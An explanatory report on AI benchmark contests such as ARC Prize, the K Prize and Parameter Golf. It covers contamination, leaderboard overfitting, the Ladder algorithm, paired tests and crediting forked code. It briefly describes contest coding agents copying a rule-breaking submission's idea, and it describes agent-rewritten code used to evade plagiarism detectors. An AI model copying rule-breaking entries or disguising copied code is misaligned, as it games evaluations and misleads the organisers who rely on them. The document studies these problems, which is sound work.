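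Refusing the test protected the tasks but left the public without a verified score for a major new model. A no-retention agreement is also hard for outsiders to check, since they can't see what a company keeps on its servers. However, there is no direct evidence that any company has trained on the semi-private tasks.

The 2026 contest shows that high scores don't require such a leak. In ARC Prize's December results, four teams passed 85% on the private tasks, which companies never receive. Their programs may still have benefited from public tasks or synthetic puzzles, including any in the training data of the open models they used.

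### Membership tests, altered tasks and canary strings

ARC Prize's testing policy relies on gaps between scores to monitor for overfitting. Another way to look for contamination is a membership test, which checks whether a model predicts the exact text of a task unusually well. This can happen if the text was in its training data. But it is hard to know how well a model would predict a task it wasn't trained on. ARC grids contain many repeated digits, so a model might predict them well even if they weren't in its training data.

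A membership test too weak to give good evidence about a single task could still show whether a model has seen a whole set. Suppose the test wrongly flags 5% of unseen tasks and correctly flags 15% of seen ones. Among 120 tasks, it should flag about 6 if the model has seen none and about 18 if it has seen them all. To establish the 5% error rate, the organizers would need comparable tasks that the model can't have seen, such as the private ones. They could safely run an open model on these tasks using their own computers. For a commercial model, they would have to send the private tasks to the company, which would also need to reveal the probabilities its model assigns to each digit.

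Altered tasks test whether a model depends on details it may have memorized. The organizers could swap the colors in a public puzzle or rotate every grid, which usually leaves the underlying rule intact. A model that had memorized the original answer would then fail. However, many ARC solvers, including NVARC's, have trained on such altered copies, so they might pass even if they had practiced on the original puzzle. Failing doesn't prove memorization either. In Štefánik and colleagues' work, altered olympiad problems misled strong models, which may have memorized answers or used a fragile method.

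A canary string is a long random sequence that a benchmark's authors put in its files. If a model can complete the sequence, its training data almost certainly included one of those files or a copy of the string. False alarms should be extremely rare, but the test can easily miss contamination, because a company might remove the string and keep the tasks, or someone might copy the puzzles into a notebook without it. Like the color codes in Gemini 3's reasoning, a completed canary string can't show how much the exposure raised a score.

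## Protecting the hidden test

Once a hidden test has leaked, or entrants have tuned their programs to it, organizers can do little except replace it. They can reduce the damage beforehand by limiting what each score reveals about the test, or by awarding prizes based on tasks for which no entrant has received feedback.

### The Ladder: new scores only for clear improvements

Most leaderboards give every submission a score. The Ladder, an algorithm that Blum and Hardt published in 2015, releases a new score only when an entry clearly beats the team's previous best. It is based on what *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls the leaderboard principle, which is that researchers only care whether a model improves on the best one so far. The leaderboard therefore needs accurate scores only for each team's best program, not for every failed experiment.

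The organizers first choose a margin, η. The algorithm then handles each submission in four steps:

1. Score the program on the hidden tasks without showing the result.
2. Compare that score with the team's displayed score plus η.
3. If the new score is higher, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it.
4. Otherwise, keep displaying the old score.

Here is an example with 120 tasks and a margin of five points.

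| Submission | Tasks solved | Actual score | Score to beat | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 21.7% | none | 20% |
| 2 | 29 | 24.2% | 25% | 20% |
| 3 | 32 | 26.7% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 35 | 29.2% | 30% | 25% |
| 5 | 31 | 25.8% | 30% | 25% |
| 6 | 37 | 30.8% | 30% | 30% |

The fourth program solved three more tasks than the third, but the entrant saw no change. If the gain was luck, the Ladder has kept the entrant from building on it, but if it was real, the entrant may abandon a good idea.

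The Ladder greatly weakens the boosting attack, which combines random answer lists that happened to score well. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker could identify about 400 such lists among 800 submissions. Under the Ladder, the attacker only learns about lists that set a new record, and only about seven of 800 random lists would do so even if any improvement counted as a record. When Blum and Hardt ran a version of the attack adapted to the Ladder, the displayed score rose no more than luck would explain. But record-only feedback can still leak a lot of information about the hidden test over thousands of submissions. Allouah and Duchi's attack used only record-setting scores and still reached first place in nearly half of its trials.

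Blum and Hardt also prove a guarantee. After t submissions on n tasks, let the error be the gap between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the team's best program so far. Then

Pr(error > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) · ln(4t/η) + 1)

The guarantee works because the displayed score can rise only about 1/η times, or 20 times with a five-point margin, so an entrant's choices can depend on the hidden tasks in far fewer ways than if every score were visible. If the margin is chosen well, the error after k submissions is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows much more slowly with k than the √(k/n) error possible with ordinary scores.

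The Ladder does little harm to honest entrants when the test is large. Blum and Hardt used it to recalculate the leaderboards of Kaggle's photo-rating contest, which had 1,785 valid submissions and 3,600 public test items. Two entries in the private top ten swapped places, three in the public top ten changed order, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

### Why 120 tasks need a large margin

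The guarantee is almost useless for a test the size of ARC's. With 100 submissions on 120 tasks, the best choice of η only limits the error to 69 points at 95% confidence. The ordinary bound for adaptive entries is even weaker.

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, gives a more optimistic rule of thumb that ignores constants and logarithms. A margin of 10 points requires about 1,000 test items, and a margin of one point requires a million. With 120 tasks, the margin would be about 20 points. Zheng also simplifies the Ladder to show only each team's best score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. With a 20-point margin, NVARC, the ARChitects, MindsAI and Barbadillo would all have appeared at 20% in 2025, although their best public scores ranged from 11.94% to 27.64%.

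Adding randomness reduces the error from about 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4 (Hardt, 2017, *Climbing a shaky ladder*). For 120 tasks, this would reduce the rough margin from 20 points to 15.

Blum and Hardt's parameter-free version sets the margin automatically, requiring a new program to beat the old one by more than one standard error of the difference between them. But this margin is very small when the two programs are nearly identical. On 120 tasks, a fork that solves everything its parent does plus two more tasks would get a new score. The method also doesn't stop people from rerunning a notebook until it scores well by chance. If the earlier example notebook, with its 20 uncertain tasks, started with an average run, 100 reruns would almost certainly raise its displayed score by at least 2.5 points.

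Sharing weakens the Ladder further. Zheng proves that if one person controls M accounts, the error can grow with the cube root of M. A person who opens a new account for each submission gets a score every time, as on an ordinary leaderboard. Teams that share code and scores are in much the same position as one person with many accounts. For 100 such teams, Zheng's rule gives a margin of 94 points on 120 tasks. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each position on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that extra accounts don't help.

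The Ladder only addresses adaptive overfitting. A fork of a strong notebook and a model that had memorized the hidden tasks would both pass every margin.

### Submission limits and coarse scores

Kaggle protects its public leaderboards mainly by limiting how often teams can submit, and to a lesser extent by rounding scores. Rounding has to be very coarse to work. Blum and Hardt prove that in contests with yes-or-no answers, the boosting attack succeeds even if scores are accurate only to within 1/√n, which is about 9 percentage points for 120 items. At the time, Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which offers no protection against this attack on any test with fewer than 10 billion items.

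Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks doesn't keep the test answers from leaking. Zheng describes an attack in which two accounts take turns changing one answer at a time. Whenever one account overtakes the other, the attacker learns that the change was correct, and can eventually get every answer right.

Submission limits reduce overfitting, but slowly. The boosting attack's gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so halving the gain requires cutting submissions by three quarters. A limit on each team also doesn't cap the total across all teams, which reached 98,208 entries in 2026. Limits make careful testing harder too, because an entrant who wants to confirm a two-point gain with eight runs of each of two versions needs 16 submissions, more than the average team made in the whole contest.

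ARC Prize limits feedback to AI companies too. Under its testing policy, they should not expect repeated rounds of testing and improvement. Its verified leaderboard requires commercial model services to have more than $10 million in monthly revenue, on the reasoning that a company with many paying customers has to build models that work well on more than a benchmark. This may discourage narrow tuning, but a large company can easily afford to train for a famous test as well.

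### Final scoring on new tasks

A final test that gives no feedback avoids the main weakness of the public leaderboard. Entrants have to finalize their programs before anyone sees a final score, so the simpler bounds for nonadaptive entries apply again. ARC's private tasks now work this way within each contest.

But publishing the final ranking also gives feedback, because it shows everyone which program did best on the hidden tasks. The next year's entrants may fork that program, and if the organizers reuse the tasks, the forks will benefit from any luck that helped it win. One published ranking should do far less damage than the thousands of running scores that entrants saw on ARC-AGI-1, but only new tasks remove the problem completely.

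The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a 2026 contest on AIcrowd, uses new tasks and is unrelated to the ARC puzzles. Entrants write programs that analyze small, randomly generated neural networks within a computing budget. In the first phase, the organizers scored each program on 50 public and 50 private networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, an entrant, marius_binner, pointed out that one submission used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. marius_binner suspected that the submission's author had tailored it to the public set.

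An organizer replied that neither set would decide the prizes. Each team could choose up to two submissions, which the organizers would rerun on networks generated from unused random seeds. They would choose the number of networks after seeing which programs qualified, so that the test could reliably distinguish the programs with the closest scores.

The same calculation shows that ARC would need about 1,000 new tasks for a true two-point lead to equal two standard errors, if the two leading programs disagree on 10% of tasks. Running 100 finalists on those tasks would cost about $20,000 at ARC Prize's 2025 valuation of about 20 cents a task. Writing and checking the tasks would probably cost much more, whereas a computer can generate 1,000 random networks almost for free.

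New final tasks protect against adaptive overfitting and leaks of the old tasks. However, a program can still score well by luck in the final run unless the organizers run it several times.

### Collecting the test after the deadline

Organizers can go further and create the test only after entries close. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the companies Databricks and Perplexity, did this in the K Prize. Konwinski (2024) announced in *konwinski prize* that it offers $1 million to the first open-source AI that exceeds 90% on a new version of SWE-bench. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real problems that people have reported in software projects on the website GitHub. The original problems are public, so later models may have trained on the solutions.

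The first round of the K Prize attracted 616 teams (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). Entries closed on March 12, 2025, and the organizers built the test from problems reported after that date, so no entry could have been trained on them. The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000 (Digital Watch, *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*).

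At the time, the best scores on SWE-bench were 75% on its "Verified" version and 34% on the harder full version. All Global News' *AI Coding Challenge Results* reports that Konwinski was unsure whether the gap came from contamination in SWE-bench or from the difficulty of collecting new problems. The entries were also probably weaker. *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* reports that the contest ran offline with limited computing power, which favored small open models. So although the 7.5% score is good evidence of what those entries could do, it is weak evidence of how much contamination had inflated other scores.

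Konwinski said in March 2025 that work on another phase had begun, but there appear to be no published results from a second round. Meanwhile, scores on the public benchmark kept rising. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described it as increasingly contaminated. By September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97%, and Vals AI no longer tested new models on the benchmark because scores were too high to be informative (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

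SWE-rebench applies a similar idea to commercial models by testing them on recent GitHub problems. One round used problems from January and February 2026. The top six models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but nearly six points apart on the new problems. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* treats this as a sign that some models had benefited from contamination. That is possible, but harder problems can also separate models that score about the same on easier ones. Scores on a small test also vary by chance, and six equally good models could easily end up six points apart on 100 problems.

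Software projects produce new problems every day, but people have to write new reasoning puzzles. First Proof (2026), which tests AI on research mathematics, shows how much work a new test can take. Its October round had only ten problems, and thirty experts spent two days grading the answers of five AI systems. The best system solved nine, but with so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 60% to 98%.

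### Generated tasks and learnable generators

A program that generates tasks automatically could easily give each contest thousands of new ones, so sampling error would nearly disappear and no task would have to be reused. This works well if the goal is to solve exactly the kind of task the program generates, as in the AIcrowd contest.

It works less well for testing whether a program can handle unfamiliar rules, because entrants can learn the generator. If the generator builds each puzzle by choosing three grid transformations in order from a list of 50, it can produce 125,000 different rules. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes about 2.3 million synthetic puzzles. A team that trained on that many puzzles from the same generator would see each rule about 18 times on average, so every hidden puzzle could have new grids and still contain no new rule.

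Keeping the generator secret only delays this. Entrants can study the public examples, guess the transformations and write a similar generator. AI companies can do this on a large scale, as *ARC-AGI-3* argues. Generated tests protect against memorized answers and adaptive overfitting, but they can make it easier to tune a method to one family of tasks.

### Why ARC-AGI-3's hidden games differ from the public ones

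ARC Prize makes the hidden tasks a different kind of challenge from the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The public games show people the format, but the organizers deliberately left out many of the rules that appear in the hidden games, so someone who masters the public games should still have a lot to discover.

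The organizers also tried to make every game different from the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. For example, two games that each needed a 200-line program would be too similar if a single 200-line program could solve both. Except on the easy opening levels, a random player also had to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a level.

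This kind of test is expensive to build. ARC Prize set up its own game studio and tested players in San Francisco three times a week. Ten people tried each game, and the organizers considered it only if at least two finished.

The large gap between public and semi-private scores in July 2026 probably comes mostly from software, so it is weaker evidence for the separation than it appears. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 98.98% on the public games, using software that has a model write and test a program describing each game's rules. The best verified score on the semi-private games at the time was 7.78%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. That model scored 95.35% on the public games with the software and 13.33% without it, which is only 5.6 points above its semi-private score.

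The hidden games did not stay difficult for long. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's standard setup. The model may have become better at learning unfamiliar games, or OpenAI may have trained it on such a wide variety of games that few of the hidden rules were new to it. The hidden games differ from the 25 public ones, but this can't rule out the second explanation, because companies can train models on games they create themselves.

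If organizers deliberately make the public and hidden sets different, a gap between scores on the two is weaker evidence of overfitting. The public games also become a poor guide to an entrant's hidden score, as Murad reported.

### ARC-AGI-4 and scores that can't be compared

ARC Prize's broader defense is to release a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, before the old hidden tasks become too exposed. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. Its tasks will focus on what the organizers call the "invention gap" by requiring new ideas instead of applying known ones. It is not yet clear how the organizers will score a new idea automatically, or how different the public and hidden tasks will be.

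Of these measures, only replacing the benchmark addresses all the ways a test can become unreliable. New tasks remove the benefit of leaked answers and accumulated feedback, and a new format makes many specialized methods useless. But the protection is temporary, because people start building tools for the new format as soon as it appears.

Changing the test also makes it harder to measure progress from one round to the next. The best private score was 55.5% in 2024, 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. The score fell in 2025 because the puzzles were harder, taking people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. First Proof has the same problem on a smaller scale. Two systems each solved two more problems in October than in the previous round, but the problems were new, so some of the gain may have come from easier problems.

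Organizers can compare scores from two tests by running some of the same programs on both. ARC Prize can do this easily because its winners publish notebooks that still run. If an old winner scores 25% on this year's tasks and a new program scores 40%, the 15-point difference is measured on the same tasks. The method fails when the new test is so hard that old programs score close to zero, as the ARChitects' 2024 program did on ARC-AGI-2.

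Reusing a few old tasks in each new test would make scores easier to compare across years, but those tasks would be the most exposed. If scores rose faster on the old tasks than on the new ones, organizers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from leaks.

### Why a better test can't identify the original work

Suppose one team spends six months developing a notebook, and 300 others submit copies. A secret, newly written test with 10,000 tasks would measure the notebook's accuracy very precisely, and all 301 teams would get nearly the same score. If the notebook uses random numbers, small differences would remain, but the original team would have the same chance of finishing first as each copier, about 1 in 301.

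The scoring system compares a program's answers with the correct ones, so the score doesn't depend on who wrote the code. Fresh tasks can show that a copied program works, but not that the person who submitted it contributed anything.

The same limit applies to programs that combine old and new work, such as Case and Danger's ensemble of AlexNot and NVARC. A larger hidden test would have measured the ensemble's accuracy better, but no one could tell from one combined score how much each solver contributed.

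Organizers need to examine the submitted programs. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* describes a 2026 contest in which entrants predict which benchmark questions AI systems will answer correctly. The organizers manually review the top submissions, and the top ten teams must publish their code to appear in the final ranking. Reviewers can then compare an entry's code with earlier programs and run its new and copied parts separately.

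## Measuring what an entry adds to published code

A contest that allows forks can still reward original work if the organizers measure how much each entry improves on code that was already public. They have the notebooks and hidden tasks to do this, but with only 120 tasks they often can't tell a small improvement from luck.

### Subtracting the public baseline

The organizers could pick a date, perhaps a month before the deadline, and use the best notebook public on that day as the baseline. They would run it several times on the private tasks and report the average and spread of its scores. Each entry's credit would be its average score minus the baseline's.

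If entries were scored by their improvement over NVARC's released model, which averages about 29%, an entry averaging 33% would earn about 4 points and an unchanged copy would earn about zero. A single run of each program isn't enough, because two runs of the same notebook typically differ by 2.7 points, based on the spread that Nguyen and Trinh measured. Averaging ten runs of each reduces the typical difference to 0.9 points. At ARC Prize's valuation of $50 a run, running the baseline and the top 20 entries ten times each would cost about $10,500.

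OpenAI used a similar rule in Parameter Golf, a 2026 contest to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes together with its training code. Entrants submitted their code publicly on GitHub. According to a copy of the contest's documentation, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (a unit of prediction error), with enough training runs to show the improvement at p < 0.01. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the company independently reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard.

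Such a rule makes it hard to set a record with a lucky run, but it doesn't test whether the gain would hold on other tasks.

Subtracting a baseline can also be unfair to teams that copied nothing. A team that writes its own solver and scores 27% would get negative credit, even if the solver handles puzzles that NVARC can't. The organizers could separately count the tasks that an entry solves and the baseline misses, since other teams could gain from combining the two solvers.

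### A paired test on 120 tasks

Suppose the baseline solves 30 of the 120 tasks and an entry built on it solves 36, a lead of 5 percentage points. The entry solves nine tasks that the baseline missed and fails three that the baseline solved. On the other 108 tasks, both programs succeed or both fail, so those tasks don't help show which is better.

If the programs were equally good, each of the 12 disagreements would be like a fair coin flip. The exact sign test, also known as McNemar's exact test, gives the probability that 12 flips would split at least as unevenly as nine to three, in either direction:

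p = 2 × (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 2¹² ≈ 0.15

The numbers in parentheses are the ways to get 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads. Chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in seven, so the 5-point lead is weak evidence. If the entry had gained 12 tasks and lost two, p would be about 0.013, which is much stronger. (Some software approximates this test when there are many disagreements, but *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25.)

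A p-value of 0.15 doesn't show that the entry is no better. Even if its changes really gain three tasks for every one they lose, a test with 12 disagreements would reach p < 0.05 only about four times in ten.

Pairing helps because a fork and its parent find mostly the same tasks easy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for the benefit:

variance of paired difference = variance of unpaired difference − 2 × covariance / n

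The covariance measures how much the two programs tend to succeed on the same tasks, and n is the number of tasks. In the example, the two programs have 27 solved tasks in common, whereas unrelated programs with the same scores would have about nine. Pairing therefore cuts the standard error of the lead from 5.8 points to 2.9.

Averaging several runs also makes smaller leads detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a test with 164 programming problems, of which models solve about half. A lead must be about 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. Averaging many answers to each problem lowers the threshold to 2 to 4 points.

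Entrants can't run this test because they see only total scores. If the published code solves 30 tasks and the entry solves 36, the entry might have gained six tasks and lost none (p = 0.03), or gained 20 and lost 14 (p = 0.39). The organizers can tell these cases apart because they have the results for each task.

Wang recommends that leaderboards release results for each question. Doing so during a contest would give entrants the kind of detailed feedback that made overfitting easier in Allouah and Duchi's experiments. ARC's organizers could instead wait until after the deadline, then publish how many tasks each leading entry gained and how many it lost.

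They would also have to allow for the number of entries. Suppose 300 teams submit unchanged copies of the earlier example notebook, which solves 20 of its tasks only half the time. On average, about three of them would beat a single run of the baseline at p < 0.05. Rerunning the apparent winners would expose most of these flukes.

### Testing each change by removing it

An entry that beats the baseline may contain five changes, of which only one helps. In an ablation, the organizers or the entrant remove one part of the program and score what remains. If the program solves 36 tasks with a new search step and 31 without it, the step adds five solved tasks in that program, subject to the same uncertainty as any other comparison.

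The shortened program has to be given the resources that the removed part was using. For example, a fair test of what AlexNot added to Case and Danger's ensemble would let NVARC, running alone, use both permitted answers and all the computing time.

Ablation, or removing one change at a time, can understate the value of changes that overlap. Suppose a baseline scores 25%, either of two changes raises it to 31%, and both together raise it to 32%. Removing either change lowers the score by only one point, so each looks nearly useless, even though together they added seven. The organizers could instead average the six points a change adds when made first and the one point it adds when made second, which credits each change with 3.5 points. But testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 versions of the program, so they would have to concentrate on the few changes that matter most.

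How much a change raises the score also depends on the program around it. A better method for choosing between candidate answers might add five points to a weak notebook and nothing to one that already has a good method.

### Declaring what an entry was built on

To choose the right comparison, the organizers need to know which code an entrant started from. In NVARC's repository, Sorokin and Puget named the earlier work they had built on. A contest could require a statement like this with every entry and use it to group forks into families on the leaderboard.

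Ranking entries by score doesn't show how much each one adds to published code. CodeSOTA's *How do we minimize language-model BPB under a 16 MB artifact budget?* traces the declared sources of some Parameter Golf entries. Submission 1530 scored better than submission 1514, but the author of 1530 had built on three other submissions.

Entrants' declarations of which code they started from become less reliable if money depends on them. An entrant could fork a notebook that scored 31%, change nothing and claim to have started from one that scored 25%, which would look like a six-point gain. Comparing everyone with the same public baseline removes the reward for this lie. Declarations are still needed, because the people who wrote the copied code may deserve credit.

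### Looking for copied code

Organizers can check declarations with plagiarism detectors such as JPlag and Moss. JPlag converts each program into a sequence of basic code elements, ignoring names and layout, and calculates how much of their sequences two programs share. Moss compares short overlapping fragments of code. Both can detect copied code even when someone has renamed the variables.

Code-similarity tools can flag independent work when a problem has few sensible solutions. Dickey (2025), in *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming*, cites an analysis in which Moss flagged 93% of submissions to some exercises of about ten lines, with no evidence of cheating. ARC notebooks are longer, but many use the same official template and load the same models, so organizers would need to exclude that shared code.

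People can also disguise copied code automatically. Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, inserted useless statements into student programs. The typical similarity that the plagiarism detector JPlag measured between a copy and its source fell to between 5% and 20%, depending on the assignment. For one assignment, that was lower than the similarity between programs students had written independently.

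A version of JPlag that removes useless statements raised the figure to at least 97% for Java programs and about 40% for C++ programs. Adding a second defense raised the C++ figure to about 74%, with little increase in false alarms. But the defenses were much less effective against copies rewritten by GPT-4, widening the gap between copies and independent work by at most 19 points.

This kind of disguise also occurs in programming contests. Participants interviewed for *FAIR* (2025), a study of AI in competitive programming, said that language models make it easier to turn shared code into many versions in different styles. Contest organizers acknowledged that their detection is never perfect.

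### Code that an AI agent has rewritten

In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the code of six open-source Python projects and had them rewrite it. The researchers asked for a complete redesign in 54 cases. JPlag similarity was below 25% in 42 of these, and 34 of those 42 programs also passed tests that checked whether they behaved like the original.

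The scores varied a lot between identical attempts. The researchers ran each of 18 combinations of project and agent three times, and in seven of them some scores were above the 25% threshold and others below it. An entrant who wanted to look independent could ask the agent again. Software libraries and distinctive values were no better as evidence of copying. The rewrites shared many of these with the original, but so did programs that the researchers had written independently for the same tasks.

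*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on rewrites of 282 software projects. The agent described what each original did, then rebuilt it without seeing the original code. The best detector that worked on the whole benchmark ranked a related pair of projects above an unrelated pair about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Given 20 candidates, it ranked the true original first in 22% of cases. In only 1% of cases, the original ranked first and the rewrite was also closer to it than independent projects in the same field were.

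Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*. They had language models paraphrase Java files, then compared short sequences of instructions in the compiled programs. The best version of this method scored 0.83, where 1 means catching every copy with no false alarms. However, they measured false alarms only on unrelated files from different projects, whereas contest entries all solve the same problem. They also chose the detection threshold that worked best on the same files they used for scoring.

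High code similarity can justify a closer look at an entry, but low similarity is poor evidence that the entrant worked independently. Scoring entries by their improvement over the public baseline is harder to game, because a rewritten copy that behaves like the original will solve about the same tasks and earn no credit, however different its code looks.

The organizers could also compare wrong answers. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill a 10-by-10 grid with ARC's ten colors, so two programs that repeatedly produce the same wrong grid probably have something in common. That may only be an open model that both teams downloaded, or a plausible mistake about a task's rule, so someone would still have to examine the code.

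### When to allow publication

Contest rules on when entrants may publish code affect how much entrants learn from one another, how hard they work and what the final ranking means.

| When entrants publish | Learning during the contest | Incentives | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | Fastest | Authors gain recognition but give up their lead | Copies can overtake original work just before the deadline |
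| At milestones | Comes in bursts | Prizes can pay authors for giving up their lead | Teams know when to expect a wave of copies |
| At any time except the last week | Fast until the final week | Much the same as with no restriction | Teams have a week to respond to the last notebook |
| Only after the deadline | Very little | Teams keep their lead but may repeat each other's work | Best reflects separate work |

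In Parameter Golf, where everyone could see submitted code immediately, OpenAI found that strong ideas spread quickly and other people refined them, but many submissions made only small changes to the leading ones. Most participants used AI coding agents. When a submission that broke the rules scored unusually well, other people's agents sometimes copied the idea and developed it further. At times OpenAI received hundreds of submissions a day and needed an AI tool to choose which ones people should check.

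A ban on publishing code in a contest's last week would help teams that might otherwise lose 300 places overnight. But an author could still publish a notebook on the last permitted day, which would give everyone a week to copy it. The ban also wouldn't stop people from passing code to friends, which is less fair than publishing it.

Waiting until after the deadline to publish code protects variety but probably lowers the best score, as in the TopCoder experiment. Milestones are a reasonable compromise for a contest that lasts several months. They also provide a natural date for fixing the baseline. The organizers could measure final entries against the best milestone notebook, so that anyone who copied it unchanged would earn nothing.

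### Paying for the best explanation

Judges can recognize contributions that scores don't measure. In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won ARC Prize's $50,000 top paper award for the Tiny Recursive Model. NVARC received half as much for the winning entry, which built on that model. Jolicoeur-Martineau won no prize for scoring, so a contest that paid only for scores would have given nothing to the person who supplied one of the winner's main components.

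OpenAI also set up a separate Parameter Golf track for experimental entries. It chose its three favorites mainly for technical interest and notes that they didn't necessarily have the best scores. A track like this gives people a reason to try a new design even if it doesn't beat one that hundreds of others have already tuned.

The drawback of using judges is that they can disagree. ARC Prize's 2026 write-up prize averages scores on six criteria, so if one judge gives two points more than another on a single criterion, the write-up's average rises by a third of a point. That could decide who receives $275,000. Judges may also favor famous teams, fashionable methods or good writing.

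Mathematical proofs are hard to grade, even though their standard is much clearer than the one for originality. Scientific American reports that in one round of First Proof, some AI-written answers were so borderline that the final scores depended partly on chance. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the project's founders, said a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions", according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*.

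The number of papers makes careful judging harder. If three judges each spent an hour on each of the 708 papers in the 2026 contest, they would need 2,124 hours in total, about a year of full-time work for one person. Shortlisting papers by score would save time but could exclude the entries the prize is meant to find.

Organizers can make judging less arbitrary by having several people rate each paper without knowing its author or score, and by publishing how much they disagreed. They could also require every write-up to name the code it builds on and include an ablation. Judges would then have some evidence for any claim that a new idea raised the score, and could ask for a rerun if they doubted it.

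### Does it matter who added what?

Some people would consider most of this measurement unnecessary. If a contest exists to advance the field, its most important product is the best system that everyone can use. Three hundred forks don't harm that system, and one small improvement to it may be worth more than an original solver that scores ten points lower. The winning MATLAB programs contained code from many people, and their users didn't need to know who wrote which line.

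This is a good argument against treating a contest rank as a precise measure of individual ability. It also weakens the case for plagiarism checks in a contest that permits copying. But people publish partly for prizes and recognition, and they may stop sharing if others repeatedly collect the money for their work. A leaderboard that shows only the best total can also hide a new method that scores 29% today but would reach 50% with more development.

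Researchers who don't care about credit still need to know which changes worked. Someone who inherits a notebook with 20 additions has limited computing time and may want to keep only the three that help. Comparing the notebook with its predecessor on the same tasks and removing additions one at a time would help identify those three.
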